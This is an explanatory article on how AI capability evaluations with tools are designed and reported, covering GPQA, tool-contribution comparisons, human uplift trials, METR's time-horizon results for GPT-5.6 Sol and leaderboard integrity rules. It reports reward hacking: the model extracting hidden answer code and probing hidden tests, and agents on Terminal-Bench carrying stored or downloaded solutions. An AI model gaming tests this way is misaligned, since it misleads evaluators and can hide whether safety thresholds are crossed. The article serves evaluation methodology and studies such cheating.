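Rules in the prompt are easy to add but also easy to get wrong. CAISI had told agents taking CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software weaknesses, not to look up any additional information about the weakness. But CAISI thought it was reasonable to download the program's source code, because human researchers do that. The rule therefore put agents that followed it literally at a disadvantage to those that ignored it. The new rule allows agents to inspect the source code but not to look up detailed analyses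 of the weakness or ready-made attacks. CAISI also found that clearer rules reduced false alarms when it reviewed transcripts.

### Questions that searching doesn't answer

David Rein and colleagues took another approach with GPQA, a benchmark they released in 2023. They let people search the web and checked that it helped little. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how they built the benchmark. Experts wrote 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Other people who held or were pursuing doctorates in the same field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting errors they identified afterwards. Skilled people from outside the field could use the whole web and averaged more than 30 minutes per question, but they scored only 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

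GPQA Diamond, the hardest version, contains 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. This selection also helps to remove faulty questions, since a question that everyone gets wrong may have a wrong answer key.

The gap between 65% and 34% is good evidence that the questions required knowledge an outsider couldn't pick up from the web in half an hour. That evidence covers only those people and the web as it was before the benchmark's release. But searching hardly changed the GPQA scores of the agents that Han and colleagues tested in 2025, so the design still worked fairly well in that respect.

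It did not keep the test difficult. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the best model scored 39% when GPQA came out, and that models passed the experts' range within about a year. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives GPT-6 Astra 96.3%, so it missed about seven questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists 26 models at 90% or higher by September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models.

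Artificial Analysis shows the experts' 65% beside these scores, which makes the models' lead look larger than it is. The 65% comes from the wider set of questions, but the researchers chose the Diamond questions partly because experts had answered them correctly.

GPQA's design was also expensive, because many experts had to test one another's questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that a new reasoning test must now include images, use longer tasks, accept answers that are hard to grade, or ask for things human experts can't do. All of these take more time and money.

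### Finding out what the tool added

A tools-on score doesn't show how much the tools contributed. The simplest comparison is to run the same model without them. *The Endless Exam* (2026) did this with GPT-6 Astra on 69 problems that ask for a mathematical construction and score it by quality. Astra produced a valid construction for every problem with or without tools, but its overall score rose from 91.90 to 143.16 when it had both code and the web. (The score is not a percentage.)

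Because Astra got both tools at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the rise. Astra may have used code to search for better constructions or found good ones online. Two more runs, one with only code and one with only the web, would help separate these explanations.

Another useful comparison is to give a weaker model the same tools. If it does nearly as well, the tools may account for most of the score. Chen and colleagues could test this because their document collection was fixed. They gave several models either BM25, an older search method that matches words, or Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a newer one that compares meanings.

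| Model | Word matching (BM25) | Newer search method | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |

These models are old, but their results show why two products' scores are hard to compare. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 added 41 points with word matching and 35 with the newer search method. Replacing word matching with the newer method added 21 points for GPT-4.1 and 14 for GPT-5. How much the model or the search tool adds therefore depends on the other. Still, GPT-5 with word matching easily beat GPT-4.1 with the newer method, so most of the difference between those two systems came from the model.

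A study that claims AI helps people has to include people in its comparison. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government evaluators, defines a human uplift study as one that compares people using AI with a status quo such as the internet. Comparing them with people who have neither AI nor the internet would credit AI with answers that people could have found with a search engine.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 1,298 adults in Britain. Each participant read a medical scenario, chose what to do on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

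The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
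| People using their usual methods | Better than people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model. If a third of the people with a model had named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about two-thirds of the time or more, but participants often didn't include it in their answers. The models' knowledge was therefore not the main obstacle, and a test of the models alone would have missed both problems. Newer models may ask better questions, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots, but the comparison is still a good one.

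The control group also needs to be defined precisely. Letting its members use their "usual methods" reflects how people actually behave, but those methods could include a chatbot. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave both groups internet access and blocked language models for the control group. The 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet. With so few successes, the study can't rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps.

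*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, again compared with internet access. The two trials differ in more than their setting, but they still give reason not to assume that help with written or programming tasks carries over to laboratory work.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

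After the runs, the evaluator has to decide how to treat attempts in which the agent cheated. In METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, this choice changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which is a measure of how difficult a task the model can complete. It first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in software engineering, machine learning or security. It then fits a curve to the model's results. In a common form of this curve, where *t* is the human time for a task,

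P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *β* controls how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work, and agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

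METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January. It normally gives a model six attempts at each task, uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and has several people review the flagged attempts. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model scores better by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

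| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule makes a different assumption about how the model would have done without the shortcut, as with Anthropic's BrowseComp corrections. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at a 20-hour task. Without cheating, it succeeds three times and fails three times, and in the other four attempts it succeeds by cheating. Counting those four as failures gives a success rate of 30%, which pulls the estimated horizon below 20 hours. Counting them as successes gives 70%, which pulls it above 20 hours. Discarding them gives 50%, which assumes that without cheating the model would have done as well in those four attempts as in the other six.

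Discarding removes evidence selectively, although it looks like a fair compromise. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The longest tasks also explain why the estimates are so far apart. They take people about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If the model seems to pass most of them, the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond them, and the horizon depends on extrapolation. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Only one of the three estimates, 11.3 hours, is below that limit, and its interval extends above it.

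The rule changes how the model compares with its competitors. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of both.

METR concluded that none of the three numbers robustly measured the model's capabilities. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. That level is a *capability threshold*, a degree of ability at which a developer has committed to taking extra precautions. METR based its judgement on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

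The conclusion was reasonable, but the time-horizon test did not establish it. OpenAI had supplied the other scores and had to approve METR's post, and the threshold would have restricted the company. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

If a developer had promised extra safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below the threshold under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two rules. Counting cheating as failure is sensible for a leaderboard, where it stops developers from benefiting from shortcuts. It is riskier for a safety threshold, because a model that cheated but could have done the task honestly may look less capable than it is. The developer should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results. If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold,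 the developer should close the loopholes, test again, and treat the threshold as possibly crossed until it knows whether it was.

### Rules for leaderboards and evaluators

Developers submit their own results to public leaderboards, so misconduct can come from them as well as from the model. Terminal-Bench therefore calls the model's shortcuts "reward hacking" and reserves "cheating" for developers who change the benchmark or give their agent information about particular tasks. CAISI, however, uses "cheating" for the model's shortcuts.

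On Terminal-Bench, OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, OB-1, and later apologised publicly. QuantFlow uploaded the tests with its agent and said this was an accident. Another agent, ForgeCode, downloaded solutions from the internet into its own instruction file, and Terminal-Bench changed the affected scores to zero.

| Question | Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
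| Can agents use the internet? | Yes, but finding a solution there scores zero | Not on coding tests; approved sites and software installation on security tests |
| What happens to an attempt with a shortcut? | It scores zero | Evaluators may discard it if such cases are rare, or mark it as a failure automatically if they are common |
| Who looks for shortcuts? | An AI judge reads every successful attempt, and developers can challenge its findings | AI reviewers flag attempts, and people check them |
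| Which transcripts do others see? | Developers must supply those of all successful attempts | Evaluators should share transcripts, a representative subset, or at least their settings and review methods |
| What if a developer breaks the rules? | Terminal-Bench removes the submission | CAISI's advice covers evaluators' own tests |

CAISI describes two ways to treat attempts that succeed through shortcuts, which are to discard them or to count them as failures. These correspond to METR's estimates of 71 hours and 11.3 hours. The choice hardly matters when cheating is rare. If 3 of 1,000 attempts succeed by cheating, either treatment changes the score by at most 0.3 percentage points. When cheating is common, CAISI's advice to count these attempts as failures is better, because discarding many attempts can leave too little evidence about the hardest tasks.

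Terminal-Bench requires transcripts only for successful attempts. Those are enough to find undeserved passes, but not to find out whether a slow harness or a broken tool caused the failures. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do also needs transcripts of the failed attempts.

Every leaderboard entry needs to run under the same conditions, including time limits. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that OB-1 first reached the leaderboard with altered limits. It ranked first again after its developer resubmitted results with the correct limits, but readers could not have known from the original score that it would. Version 4.0 of the benchmark gives every task eight hours, and the leading models now rarely run out of time.

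### What a report should include

The following invented report covers one score. An evaluator could adapt it to most tests with tools.

| Condition | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can repair newly reported bugs in unfamiliar Python code with the help of public manuals |
| Outside the claim | Work without tools, other programming languages, bugs that nobody has reported |
| Model and harness | Exact model version, reasoning setting and harness version; the harness keeps the model's reasoning and summarises old history |
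| Items | 200 bugs in one company's private code, all newer than the model's training data |
| Tools allowed | Command line, 40 websites with manuals, and a copy of the package registry from before the first fix |
| Kept out of reach | The fixes, later project history, scoring tests and all other websites |
| Instructions | Full text attached, including the rule against looking for a fix |
| Limits | Two hours and $10 per attempt; 4% of attempts ran out of time |
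| Attempts | Three per bug, 600 in total, with none left out |
| Scoring | Hidden tests; programmers checked 60 random results and disagreed with two |
| Transcript review | Two models read all 600 transcripts; people checked 45 flagged attempts and confirmed that 18 had passed by a shortcut |
| Main score | 62.0% (372 of 600), counting the 18 as failures, a rule chosen before the test |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval from 56% to 68%, allowing for repeated attempts at the same bug |
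| Score under other rules | 63.9% if the 18 are discarded, 65.0% if they count as successes |
| Same model without the websites | 57% |
| Older model with the same tools | 41% |
| Programmers with the same tools and time | 71% |
| Independence | An outside evaluator ran the test; the developer paid for it and could remove trade secrets from the report but not change its conclusions |
| Available to others | The scoring program, its version number, and transcripts for 20 bugs no longer in use |

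The scores under the three rules differ by only three points here, so readers can use the result without settling the argument about cheating. The manuals seem to have added about five points, and the older model's 41% suggests that the tools alone don't explain the score. A one-sentence news summary could say that the agent repaired 62% of new bugs in one company's code when it could consult manuals. "The model scores 62% on coding" would leave out the conditions readers need to interpret the number.
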